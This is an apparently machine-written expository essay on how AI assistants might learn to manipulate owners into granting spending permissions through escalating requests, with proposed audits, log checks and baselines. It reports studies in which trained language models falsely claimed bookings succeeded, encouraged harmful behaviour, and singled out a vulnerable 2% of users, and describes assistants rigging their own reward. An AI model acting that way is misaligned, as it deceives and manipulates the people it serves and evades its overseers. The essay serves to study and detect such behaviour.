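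A riggable learning process is one in which the agent's own actions can push the expected result in a chosen direction. The expected result is the average of the reward functions, weighted by their probabilities:

Σ P(h | policy) × P(R | h) × R, summed over all histories h and reward functions R

The policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. If the sum is the same for every policy, from every point in the history, the process is unriggable.

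An uninfluenceable process meets a stricter condition. Facts about the world settle which reward function is right, or how probable each one is, and the history matters only as evidence about those facts. With μ standing for a way the world might be:

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h), summed over all μ

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes are influenceable. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Banking earns a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1.

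| What the child expects | What choosing a parent does | Type of process |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, with equal chances of either career | Nothing, since both would report the same fact | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to name either career, independently | Nothing on average, but it decides the career if they disagree | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | It decides the career | Riggable |

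In the last case the child asks the mother, and would do so even if it lost a point under either career by asking, because it would still end up with 9 instead of 1. If both parents would say doctor, however, the child does better by its own reckoning if it never asks, stays undecided and takes the banker's money. The household assistant has a similar reason to rely on a default when it expects the owner to refuse.

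The 30% and 38.3% figures describe a riggable process. Suppose the assistant treats the owner's answer as settling whether she wants it to buy things. It gets a reward of 10 for running her purchases if she says yes and 1 for leaving them alone if she says no. The average reward is then 0.30 × 10 + 0.70 × 1 = 3.70 for a direct request and 0.383 × 10 + 0.617 × 1 = 4.45 for the sequence. The assistant gains from the sequence as long as asking the extra question lowers its reward by less than 0.75.

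Making the process unriggable wouldn't be enough to protect individual owners. An assistant might find one sequence that makes wealthy owners more likely to accept and another that makes poorer owners less likely to, leaving overall acceptance at 30%. The average reward function would stay the same, but the assistant would have more money to spend.

Armstrong and colleagues propose a counterfactual remedy. An agent told to maximize whatever someone writes in an envelope an hour from now can do the writing itself. If it must instead maximize what someone would have written had the agent never been switched on, it learns nothing about its goal from its own writing. The household assistant could similarly aim at the answer the owner would have given to a direct request in the first week. Its later questions could then help it estimate that answer but could not change it.

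This has several drawbacks. The assistant needs a good model of the owner, because nobody observes what she would have said in a conversation that didn't happen. Designers also have to choose which imagined conversation to use as the default. In one of Armstrong and colleagues' experiments, the counterfactual agent treated the mother's answer as correct only because the designers' default route led to her. If the value an owner places on an hour depends on which question comes first, the designers' choice of default conversation determines that value.

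The remedy can also exclude what an owner has since learned by watching the assistant work. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. To let the owner correct the assistant at any time, a designer must therefore accept some risk that the assistant will influence those corrections.

### Eight ways to score a changing person

Armstrong and colleagues' stricter condition assumes that something outside the agent's control settles the right reward function. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) instead model people whose preferences change. Their Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process adds the person's cognitive state to the usual mathematical description of an agent, which consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and rewards.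 The cognitive state consists of her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects her judgement. The agent's actions can change this state, and each cognitive state has its own reward function.

In their example, Bob doesn't want an AI system to show him conspiracy theories. If it shows him one anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. He rates the first one at −100 and each later one at +100. A system that maximizes his satisfaction at each moment will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. No policy is best by both Bob's original standard and his new one, and mathematics alone can't settle which should count.

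Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives:

| Objective | Whose judgement scores the outcome | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as she is at each moment | Rewards making her easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person as she is at the end, judging everything | Ignores her earlier objections to being changed |
| Initial reward | The person as she was at the start | Can lock in her first preferences |
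| Natural shifts reward | The person as she would have become without the system | Gives up on helping her improve beyond that |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, if her preferences develop as they would have without the system | May allow little except doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person now, judging only the next step | Allows influence that pays off at once, and limits what the system can do |
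| Privileged reward | A version of the person that the designer considers correct | Requires someone to choose that version |
| ParetoUD | Every version of the person that the system could bring about | May allow only doing nothing |

ParetoUD requires that every possible version of the person find the outcome at least as good as having no system. Among the policies that meet this requirement, it selects one that can't be improved for any version without making another version worse off.

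Carroll and colleagues show that scoring a system by its owner's initial preferences is an incomplete defence against foot-in-the-door. The system gains nothing by satisfying preferences she acquires later, but it can still be rewarded for changing her. They adapt the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his original ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one, even though he now objects. Initial preferences can also be bad. If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system works to keep him that way.

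They conclude that each objective either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be useful. They liken RLHF to final reward because people judge a response after it has affected them. By that standard, an assistant that steers its owner into letting it spend money has succeeded if she is content afterwards. Under initial reward, her first refusal would still bind the assistant even after a year of good service.

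ParetoUD may suit the household assistant better than the general verdict suggests. Warnings about clashing appointments would probably satisfy the owner both in her first week and a year later, so the assistant could still do useful work. It would not spend money if either version of her would object. But it is hard to list all the people she might become, and one imaginable version who dislikes calendar warnings would rule those out too.

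### Shorter horizons

A developer can also limit how far ahead the training rewards reach, so that the system gets no credit for plans that take longer than that. Suppose an assistant can begin with a small request about the calendar or one to play music, and later asks about spending. Owners accept the calendar request 90% of the time, and it raises later acceptance of spending to 38.3%. They accept the music request 92% of the time, and it leaves later acceptance at 30%. Rewarding every yes over both steps favours the calendar request, with 1.283 expected acceptances against 1.22, while rewarding only the next answer favours the music request. A short horizon therefore stops training from selecting an opening question for its effect on the next one, although it still favours an easy opening.

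Carroll and colleagues also consider simple cases in which a person's preferences can change once and never change back. They prove that if her average reward after the change is higher than the best she could have without it, a system that maximizes real-time reward will cause the change once it plans far enough ahead. This holds whether or not she would have wanted the change beforehand.

But a short horizon can leave out the harms of influence as well as its benefits. Clickbait, a headline that promises more than the article delivers, gets a click now but loses the reader's trust later, and a system optimized only one step ahead doesn't account for that loss. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. An assistant with a short horizon would likewise not account for an owner who felt pestered and stopped using it in the autumn.

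Short horizons also make a system less capable. A tutor may have to set exercises that a student dislikes today, and an assistant may have to ask dull questions before it can plan a move to another city. A firm that accepts this loss would have to keep its product tests from reintroducing the longer horizon. If it trains each reply separately but keeps whichever version collects the most permissions in a month, it is still optimizing over a month.

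### Language models trained on simulated approval

Williams and colleagues tested what language models learn from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and rated the conversations. The researchers trained the model to produce more of what was rated well and less of what was rated badly, then repeated the process with new conversations from the updated model.

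| Setting | Replies per conversation | What training produced |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy: the user wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | 1 | Encouragement of the harmful behaviour |
| Booking: the user wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails | 2 | False claims of success, or attempts to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice: the user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | 2 | Advice that left out the dangers |
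| Politics: the user asks about a divisive topic | 1 | Strong agreement, even with extreme views |

In the booking setting, the trained model also sometimes ignored the failure and asked the user for more information. This is the closest the experiments come to step-by-step elicitation. These questions kept the conversation pleasant without helping the user, and training favoured them because admitting the error brought bad ratings.

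The researchers then made most of the therapy users give sensible feedback. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to give it to them while behaving properly with almost everyone else. It identified these users using background information in the conversation. At first, the backgrounds described these users as gullible or overdependent, but the result held without that description.

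For the household assistant, this weakens the objection that foot-in-the-door effects are small on average. If only a few owners give way when reminded of earlier permissions, training could teach the assistant to remind those owners in particular. The average effect across all owners might then be close to zero. But this requires a cue that identifies these owners, and nobody knows whether susceptibility to graded requests comes with a cue as clear as those in the experiment.

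Adding standard safety examples did little to prevent the harmful behaviour, even when they made up to three-quarters of the training data. Using another language model to remove problematic conversations from the training data often reduced the harm. In the booking setting, however, this filtering led the model to stop lying about success and instead discourage people from booking, which is harder to spot. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often failed to distinguish the harmful models from the original. The same kinds of harm appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

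These results are limited because the users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues told the simulators how to react. They call the advice setting unrealistic because its users always enjoyed the harmful choice. The experiments show that training finds users' weaknesses when they exist, but not how many real users have them. The researchers argue that even a small minority of such users would be enough, which is plausible for flattery and for errors that no user can see.

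They also tried training on conversations of up to ten steps, where a foot-in-the-door sequence would have room to develop. The training was unstable and did not significantly increase harm compared with one or two steps. They suspect their method was too weak for longer conversations and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective. The result is equally consistent with longer sequences adding little.

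Han and colleagues later confirmed in a live test that training on real users' reactions changes what a deployed chatbot does and how people respond. The habits they reported, a bubblier tone and effusive goodbyes, were far milder than those in the simulations. Users gave a heart to only about 1 message in 1,000, so a 28% increase amounts to roughly 0.3 more hearts per 1,000 messages.

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) used reinforcement learning to make a small language model better at persuading another one. The improvement carried over to two other models not used in the training. The trained model was still less persuasive than much larger ones, and the tests involved no people.

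### Whether any system has learned the sequence

No published study appears to show a trained system learning to make a small request because doing so raises acceptance of a larger one. Han and colleagues based rewards on reactions to single replies. The students in Wan and colleagues' simulations had fixed learning styles, so an early question could reveal a student's style but not change it.

An experiment could test this with two sets of simulated owners. In the first set, as in the example above, 30% would accept the spending request when asked directly and 38.3% would accept it after a calendar request. In the second set, 30% would accept it either way. Researchers would train one copy of a model on each set. They would reward only acceptance of the spending request, because if they rewarded every yes, both copies would learn to start with the calendar request to earn that extra approval.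 If only the copy trained on the first set came to ask about the calendar first, it would have learned to use the order effect.

That would show that training can find such an effect in simulated owners who have it. To learn whether training would find one in people, researchers would have to let a model choose the order of its requests to real owners and train it on their answers. They would also need a direct-request control, because otherwise acceptance could rise just because the model had learned to explain itself better.

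## Detecting the influence of the sequence on the answers

To find out whether its small requests make owners agree to larger ones, the firm behind the household assistant has to separate the effect of those requests from the effect of what owners learned along the way:

acceptance after the sequence − acceptance after the same information without the requests

### Four groups of owners

The firm could randomly assign new owners to four groups, or arms. Eight weeks after installation, the assistant in every arm asks for permission to spend money, so the season and the time since purchase are the same for everyone.

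| Arm | What happens before the spending request |
|---|---|
| Direct request | The assistant asks for no permissions and gives no demonstrations |
| Information only | It demonstrates what it could do with a calendar, the heating and delivery messages, but asks for nothing |
| Rising sequence | It gives the same demonstrations and asks to read the calendar, then to adjust the heating, then to answer delivery messages |
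| Reordered sequence | It gives the same demonstrations and makes the same three small requests in the opposite order |

Three comparisons separate the possible causes:

- The information-only arm minus the direct-request arm gives the effect of contact and of what owners learn from it.
- The rising arm minus the information-only arm gives the effect of the small requests.
- The rising arm minus the reordered arm gives the effect of starting small and building up.

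If owners in the rising and reordered arms accept the spending request equally often, and more often than owners in the information-only arm, then the small requests affect acceptance but their order does not. The spending request has to come last in the reordered arm, because otherwise owners could answer it before any other request, as in the direct-request arm.

Three of these arms correspond to groups in the first experiment in *Compliance without pressure* (Freedman and Fraser, 1966). Contact alone raised compliance by 5.6 percentage points, and answering the questions about soap raised it by another 25.0. The 95% confidence intervals run from about −14 to 26 points for contact and from about 3 to 47 points for the questions, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered more. It had no reordered arm, which would have needed at least two small requests.

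The information-only arm is the hardest to design, but *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) offers a model. Some participants discussed a dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions to help them reason without recommending anything. The control group read an AI-written response in the same interface, under the same "Thinking partner" label, but could not reply. Everyone then completed the same questionnaires. The household assistant could likewise send its usual messages with a "Next" button instead of an "Allow" button.

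The two arms would still not have identical information, because an owner who shares her calendar also sees how the assistant handles it. The comparison between the rising and information-only arms will therefore overstate the pressure from having agreed if the assistant works well, and understate it if the assistant makes mistakes. Switching the permissions on for a trial would give both arms the same experience, but joining the trial is also a form of agreement.

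Talking to an AI system can also change people's answers when nobody is trying to persuade them. *DeliberationBench* (2026), a randomized test of how language models influence views on policy, included a control condition partly because half of its twelve topics concerned AI chatbots, and people might change their views about chatbots just by talking to one. The same could happen to an owner deciding how far to trust an assistant.

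If a language model chooses its own wording, no two owners in an arm will have the same conversation. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) therefore treats the system's whole rule for conversing as what researchers assign. The estimated effect is an average over all the conversations the rule could produce, which may differ in content, tone and length. The method assumes that one person's conversation doesn't change the system another person talks to. An assistant that learns from all its owners, or that the firm updates during the audit, would violate this assumption. To satisfy it, the firm would have to freeze the software and keep the arms' data apart.

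### Sorting and influence

Like Freedman and Fraser in their billboard experiment, the firm has to count everyone who received the small request, including owners who refused it. Otherwise the small request can appear to make people more likely to agree to a later one, when those who accepted it were simply more willing to begin with.

Suppose that 90% of owners share their calendars, that only 5% of the others would allow spending, and that 30% of all owners would allow it whatever came before. Among the owners who shared their calendars, the rate is

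(30% − 0.10 × 5%) / 0.90 = 32.8%

A firm that compared only these owners with the direct-request arm would report a 2.8-point effect that does not exist. Comparing them with the owners who refused would be far more misleading, because the difference between 32.8% and 5% would suggest that sharing a calendar made people more than six times as likely to allow spending.

The same arithmetic helps when there is some influence. In the earlier example where the sequence raised overall acceptance from 30% to 38.3%, 42% of those who shared their calendars then allowed spending. The gap between 42% and 30% consists of 2.8 points of sorting and 9.2 points of influence. The firm can also calculate the influence on these owners by dividing the overall effect by the share who agreed to the small request:

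8.3 / 0.90 = 9.2 points

This assumes that the request had no effect on the people who refused it. Kraut's experiment with donors gives some reason to doubt it, since refusers who were called uncharitable gave less the next time. The 8.3-point difference between whole arms doesn't depend on this assumption.

Owners who uninstall the assistant before the spending request also count as not allowing spending. Suppose the small requests annoy the wariest 5% of owners into uninstalling, and none of them would have allowed spending. If they were left out, the acceptance rate would rise from 30% to 31.6% even though no one had become more willing.

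### How many owners the audit needs

The usual formula for comparing two acceptance rates, p₁ and p₂, gives the number of people needed in each arm. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% threshold, it is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Detecting a difference between rates of 30% and 38.3% takes about 510 people per arm, the same as for the product test. With 36 per arm, as in the 1966 study, the chance of detecting it would be about 12%.

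The other comparisons need larger arms because each measures only part of the same effect. If contact accounts for a little under a fifth of the difference, as in the 1966 experiment, owners in the information-only arm would accept 31.5% of the time, and the firm would need about 770 owners per arm to distinguish that rate from 38.3%. If reversing the small requests removed half of the effect, distinguishing the rising arm from the reordered arm would take about 2,100 owners per arm, or 8,400 in all.

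Testing three comparisons also makes a false alarm more likely. Dividing the 5% threshold by three corrects for this, but it raises the smallest of these required sample sizes from about 510 to about 680 per arm. A firm that runs a much smaller audit and finds no effect has little reason to conclude that its sequence is harmless.

### Asking again after a delay

Some weeks later, the firm can repeat the spending request in every arm without mentioning earlier answers or showing the current setting. If owners in the rising arm agreed mainly because they had just agreed to other things, their acceptance rate should fall towards the rate in the information-only arm.

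If it doesn't fall, the firm still can't rule out pressure. Owners may have learned something that still seems true, come to see themselves as people who delegate, or remembered their last answer. A fall can also mislead, because more owners in the rising arm will have granted the spending permission, and some will have had a bad experience with it. The firm could avoid this by repeating the question before any purchases. It could also have a survey company ask, so that owners feel no obligation to the assistant.

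People also change their answers when nobody has tried to influence them. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens by asking people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The researchers analysed 404 participants who completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks. Each session contained 60 comparisons, including six that appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the patients and of their characteristics so that participants would not recognize the repeats.

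On average, participants departed from their own most common answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They did so more often when the choice was difficult. If everyone did so at the same rate, two answers from the same person to the same question would differ about 11% (2 × 0.06 × 0.94) to 32% (2 × 0.20 × 0.80) of the time.

Not all of this was necessarily noise. Participants with steadier answers tended to rely on fewer of the patients' characteristics as the sessions went on, perhaps because they were getting tired or because they had worked out what mattered to them. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should ignore changes caused by tiredness and follow those that reflect what people have worked out, but that it can't tell the two apart from choices alone. They recommend also asking people for their reasons.

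In a smaller retest, reported in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of AI answers to their own past questions, then repeated the task three days later with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). Agreement was 73.9% where they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better, although chance could explain that difference. The other 24 comparisons may include ties as well as reversals, because participants could also rate the two answers about the same.

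Neither study concerned permissions, and ten people are too few for a precise estimate. But it would not be unusual for a fifth of owners to answer differently when the assistant repeats its spending request. The firm has to check whether answers change more often, or in a different direction, in the rising arm than in the others.

The firm could also ask for owners' views before the audit starts. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports a trial in which participants first said whether they would choose an AI system, a person or both for talking about personal issues, and were then told to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. An opening question shows each owner's starting view, but it may also make owners reluctant to contradict themselves later. To check for this, the firm could ask the question of only a randomly chosen half of each arm.

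### Which way the answers change

There is no obvious reason why ordinary instability in owners' answers would favour the firm. If owners' views as a whole stay the same and only noise changes their answers, about as many should switch from no to yes as from yes to no.

Suppose the assistant asks 1,000 owners about spending, makes its small requests, and then asks about spending again. The first time, 300 accept. With noise alone, perhaps 100 would switch in each direction, leaving the total at 300. If instead 140 switch to yes and 57 to no, the total rises to 383. Noise alone would almost never produce such an uneven split.

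This directional test needs a group of its own, because asking about spending at the start changes the sequence. An owner who has already refused may stick to her refusal, or may see the smaller requests as concessions. An uneven result can also have causes other than pressure:

- Owners may have learned that the assistant is reliable. The information-only arm should show a similar change if so.
- The assistant may repeat its request only after a refusal. Suppose an owner doesn't want it to spend money but taps the wrong button 5% of the time. After ten requests there is a 40% chance that she has given permission by mistake, and the assistant never asks whether she meant it.
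- Owners may become careless. If they accidentally reverse 10% of their later answers, acceptance rises from 30% to 34%, because there are more refusals than acceptances to reverse.
- Some people tend to agree with whatever someone asks them.

To check for carelessness and general agreeableness, the firm can include requests that would reduce the assistant's powers, such as "Shall I stop reading your calendar?" Owners who are merely agreeable should accept these requests more often too. If acceptance rises only for requests that extend the assistant's powers, agreeableness is a poor explanation for the rise.

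Inconsistent raters can also be biased in one direction even when no system is steering them. Ghafouri and colleagues examined a dataset in which people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. One possible reason is that a careless rating of a very harmful prompt has more room to be too low than too high. The household firm should therefore compare the direction of change across randomly assigned arms rather than assume that noise is symmetrical.

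### Signs in the logs

A firm that hasn't run an experiment can still search its records for suspicious patterns. No published study appears to have tested how well this works, and each pattern has an innocent explanation.

| Pattern in the logs | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|
| Each request is slightly larger than the last one the owner accepted | The designers put low-risk permissions first |
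| Reminders of earlier permissions appear mostly before large requests | Large requests need more context |
| Reminders mention permissions but leave out refusals | The software stores settings and doesn't store refusals |
| The assistant repeats refused requests but never reopens accepted ones | Owners asked it to check back later |
| Owners answer each request faster than the one before | They have learned how the requests work |
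| Owners withdraw permissions after seeing the full list | They no longer use those features |

False alarms will be common if few assistants exploit earlier answers. Suppose 50 of 1,000 assistants do, and a monitoring program flags 40 of them. If it also flags a fifth of the other 950, because they too start with low-risk permissions, it produces 190 false alarms. Only 40 of the 230 flagged assistants, or 17%, would be exploiting earlier answers.

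Looking at several patterns together should help. Cautious design explains why requests grow, but not why the assistant would quote an owner's permissions and leave out her refusals. Missing records could explain that, and the firm can check its database for gaps.

Logs become much more informative if the firm adds some randomness. For example, it could leave the reminder out of a random half of the spending requests. The difference in acceptance rates between the two halves then measures the reminder's effect, without the firm having to guess why the assistant included it.

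### Why prediction accuracy misses the problem

Developers usually test how well a preference model predicts answers they held back from training. An experiment by Wu shows that this measure can change little when the training data is bad. Wu took about 160,000 pairs of AI responses that people had compared, swapped the "better" and "worse" labels on a random share of them, and trained reward models on the result, leaving the test labels unchanged.

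| Labels swapped in training | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 17.4 points |

A developer would probably not notice a 0.9-point fall in accuracy. Yet the model trained with 10% of labels swapped ranked about 11% of the test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels. Accuracy fell so little because many of the rankings that became wrong were offset by others that became correct.

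Random swaps also weaken a model's preferences before they reverse them. If 80% of people prefer response A, swapping 10% of the labels lowers its recorded share to 74% (0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20%). Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap in scores shrinks from 1.39 to 1.05. Response A still scores higher, so a test that only checks the ranking would miss the change. In Wu's two models, the average gap halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong for the smaller model and about 33% for the larger.

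Swaps did much more damage when Wu concentrated them on close decisions. Swapping the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps reversed 40% of the smaller model's rankings, while swapping those with the largest gaps reversed 23%. This matters for sequential requests if, as seems likely, people without a strong view are the easiest to influence.

More sensitive tests did detect the swaps. Comparing five models trained on clean labels with five trained on swapped ones revealed the swaps even at the 10% level. Comparing a single model with a clean one detected them 64% of the time at the 10% level and every time at the 20% level. But ordinary developers don't train that many copies or have labels they know are clean.

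The effect of a sequence could be even harder to detect. Wu's swaps were random and did not change the test labels, whereas a sequence pushes many answers in one direction and also affects the test answers. A model that perfectly predicts what owners say after the rising sequence would have a measured accuracy of 100%, although at least 8.3% of those owners would have answered a direct request differently.

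The direct-request arm provides a comparison unaffected by the sequence, which is usually missing. If the firm trains its model on answers from the rising arm and tests it on the direct-request arm, the model will predict 38.3% acceptance, but only 30% of owners in that arm accept. The firm can detect this gap without knowing which answers the sequence changed.

### Estimating the shift before release

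An audit measures a sequence that real owners have already gone through. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose estimating the effect of a new system before anyone uses it. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect records of what past users saw and what they chose.
2. Train a model to infer each user's current preferences from that history and predict her next choice.
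3. Let the new system interact with simulated users based on this model, and follow how their preferences change.
4. Compare those changes with the changes under a baseline that the designers consider safe.

Researchers score the items that users choose under the new system twice, once by the preferences users have developed under that system and once by the preferences they would have under the baseline. A large gap between the scores means that users like the items only because the system has changed their preferences.

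Carroll and colleagues used two baselines: users' initial preferences and the preferences users would develop if they received random recommendations. To penalize unwanted shifts, they trained a system on the sum of three scores for the value of the chosen items, one under users' current preferences and one under each baseline.

| System | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommendations | Sum |
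|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Trained for long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Trained for the long term with the penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The system trained for long-term engagement did best when judged by its users' current preferences. Its users would have been slightly worse off, by either baseline, than if they had been shown items of no value to them. The penalized system's higher sum is not surprising, since it was trained to maximize that sum. The drop in engagement of about 30% compared with the unpenalized long-term system is more informative, and is a serious loss for a firm that depends on engagement.

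These results come from simulated users whose preferences changed according to a rule the researchers chose, in a setting they designed to reward manipulation. The estimates were also far too optimistic for the system that most needed attention. When the researchers trained systems on the learned user model, the model estimated a sum of 7.17 for the unpenalized system, more than double the true figure of 3.36. For the penalized system, the estimate was close, at 15.15 against 15.52. The method still ranked the two systems correctly.

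To use this method, the household firm would need records of owners who received requests in different orders. If every past owner went through the same escalating sequence, the records would contain little information about how people answer a direct request, and a model trained on them could not reliably predict those answers.

Kanwal and Tran (2026) turn the idea into a limit in *Constructive Alignment*. At each point in time, they measure the distance between a person's expected preferences under the AI system and under a baseline system. They call their rule bounded influence, and it has two parts:

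- The distance must never exceed a fixed maximum.
- The distances added up over the whole period must stay within a total budget.

Suppose the assistant's requests raise an owner's willingness to delegate above what it would otherwise have been, by 2 percentage points after one month, 4 after two, 6 after three and 8 after four. If the rule allows at most 5 points, the assistant breaks it in the third month. The four monthly figures add up to 20 points.

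The rule would need some changes before a firm could use it. Kanwal and Tran intend the fixed maximum to limit how fast preferences change, but as written it limits how far they have moved at any given time. A sudden jump of 4 points and a gradual rise to 4 points would both pass. The total also counts a lasting change every month, so a single lasting shift of 2 points uses up 24 points of the budget in a year. And if a firm averaged its owners' preferences before measuring the distance, opposite shifts in different owners would cancel out. Measuring the distance separately for each owner would avoid this, but would require a good model of each one.

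### The dispute over the baseline

Every estimate of this kind depends on the baseline. In the invented figures below, 38.3% of owners accept the rising sequence, and the choice of baseline determines whether the sequence appears to have a substantial influence or almost none.

| Baseline | Acceptance under the baseline | Shift attributed to the rising sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 30.0% | 8.3 points |
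| Information only | 31.5% | 6.8 points |
| The same requests in random order | 36.0% | 2.3 points |
| A human housekeeper who asks for more responsibility over time | 38.0% | 0.3 points |

Carroll and colleagues call initial preferences a very crude baseline, since people also change their preferences without any interference.

They would ideally compare how people develop when using a recommender with how they would develop if they had direct access to all content and could take it all in. In practice, they use random recommendations as the baseline, because these remove the system's control over what people see. A random baseline works less well for permissions, because an assistant that makes its requests in random order will still ask many owners for something small before something large. If agreeing to anything makes people more willing to agree again, this baseline already includes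 much of the influence that the firm wants to measure.

Kanwal and Tran think the right baseline depends on the setting. For many systems it could be minimal intervention, while for an educational system it could be a human tutor, who also changes what students want. They add that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate when a person is already on a harmful course, as with addiction. Human baselines are difficult because people use foot-in-the-door tactics too. If the housekeeper in the table got her responsibilities by pressing her employer to be consistent, comparing the assistant with her would make the same pressure look normal.

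*DeliberationBench* takes its policy topics from Deliberative Polls, in which a sample of citizens discuss an issue with access to balanced information. The firm could also compare its owners with people who had discussed the case for and against letting software spend their money. This standard is attractive for a decision with lasting consequences, but few people would take part in a discussion about a minor one, such as a calendar permission.

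The information-only arm is the right comparison for testing whether earlier requests changed the answers, but no experiment can determine whether such a change is acceptable. If an owner has only a rough idea of what she wants, a direct request is also only one possible starting point, so even the 30% is not a neutral measure of preferences. A firm can at least report its results against several baselines, chosen before it sees which one makes its product look best.

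### What small teams and large firms can check

A team with a few hundred users can't run a conclusive four-arm audit. With 100 owners per arm, it would have an 80% chance of detecting the effect only if the sequence raised acceptance from 30% to about 49%. But it can do several cheaper things:

- It can repeat a few questions some days later with the earlier answers hidden. Ghafouri and colleagues think that even a small set of repeated items can be informative, though nobody knows the minimum that would make a useful difference.
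- It can randomize the order of its questions and the first price it mentions from the day it launches. This costs almost nothing, and the data become more useful as the number of users grows.
- It can read transcripts for one-sided reminders and for requests that return after every refusal.
- It can run the assistant with scripted owners whose answers never depend on order. This won't reveal how people respond, but it will show whether the assistant keeps pressing them.
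- It can show some users the full list of what they have allowed and ask whether they would allow it today.

A large firm can run the full audit, follow owners for months, and repeat both whenever it changes the model. It can also keep a permanent direct-request group. If it gains a million owners a year and assigns 1% of them to this group, it gets 10,000 answers a year that no earlier request has influenced. It can use these answers to test its preference model and to train the kind of user model that Carroll and colleagues describe.

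Effects confined to a few people are detectable only in a large deployment. In Williams and colleagues' simulations, models learned through training to single out a vulnerable 2% of users and treat the rest properly. If 2% of owners were susceptible to reminders, and reminders raised their acceptance from 30% to 49%, overall acceptance would rise by less than half a percentage point. To detect the effect among those owners, the firm would need about 100 of them in each arm, which would require about 5,000 owners per arm. It would also need a way to identify them that doesn't depend on their answers.
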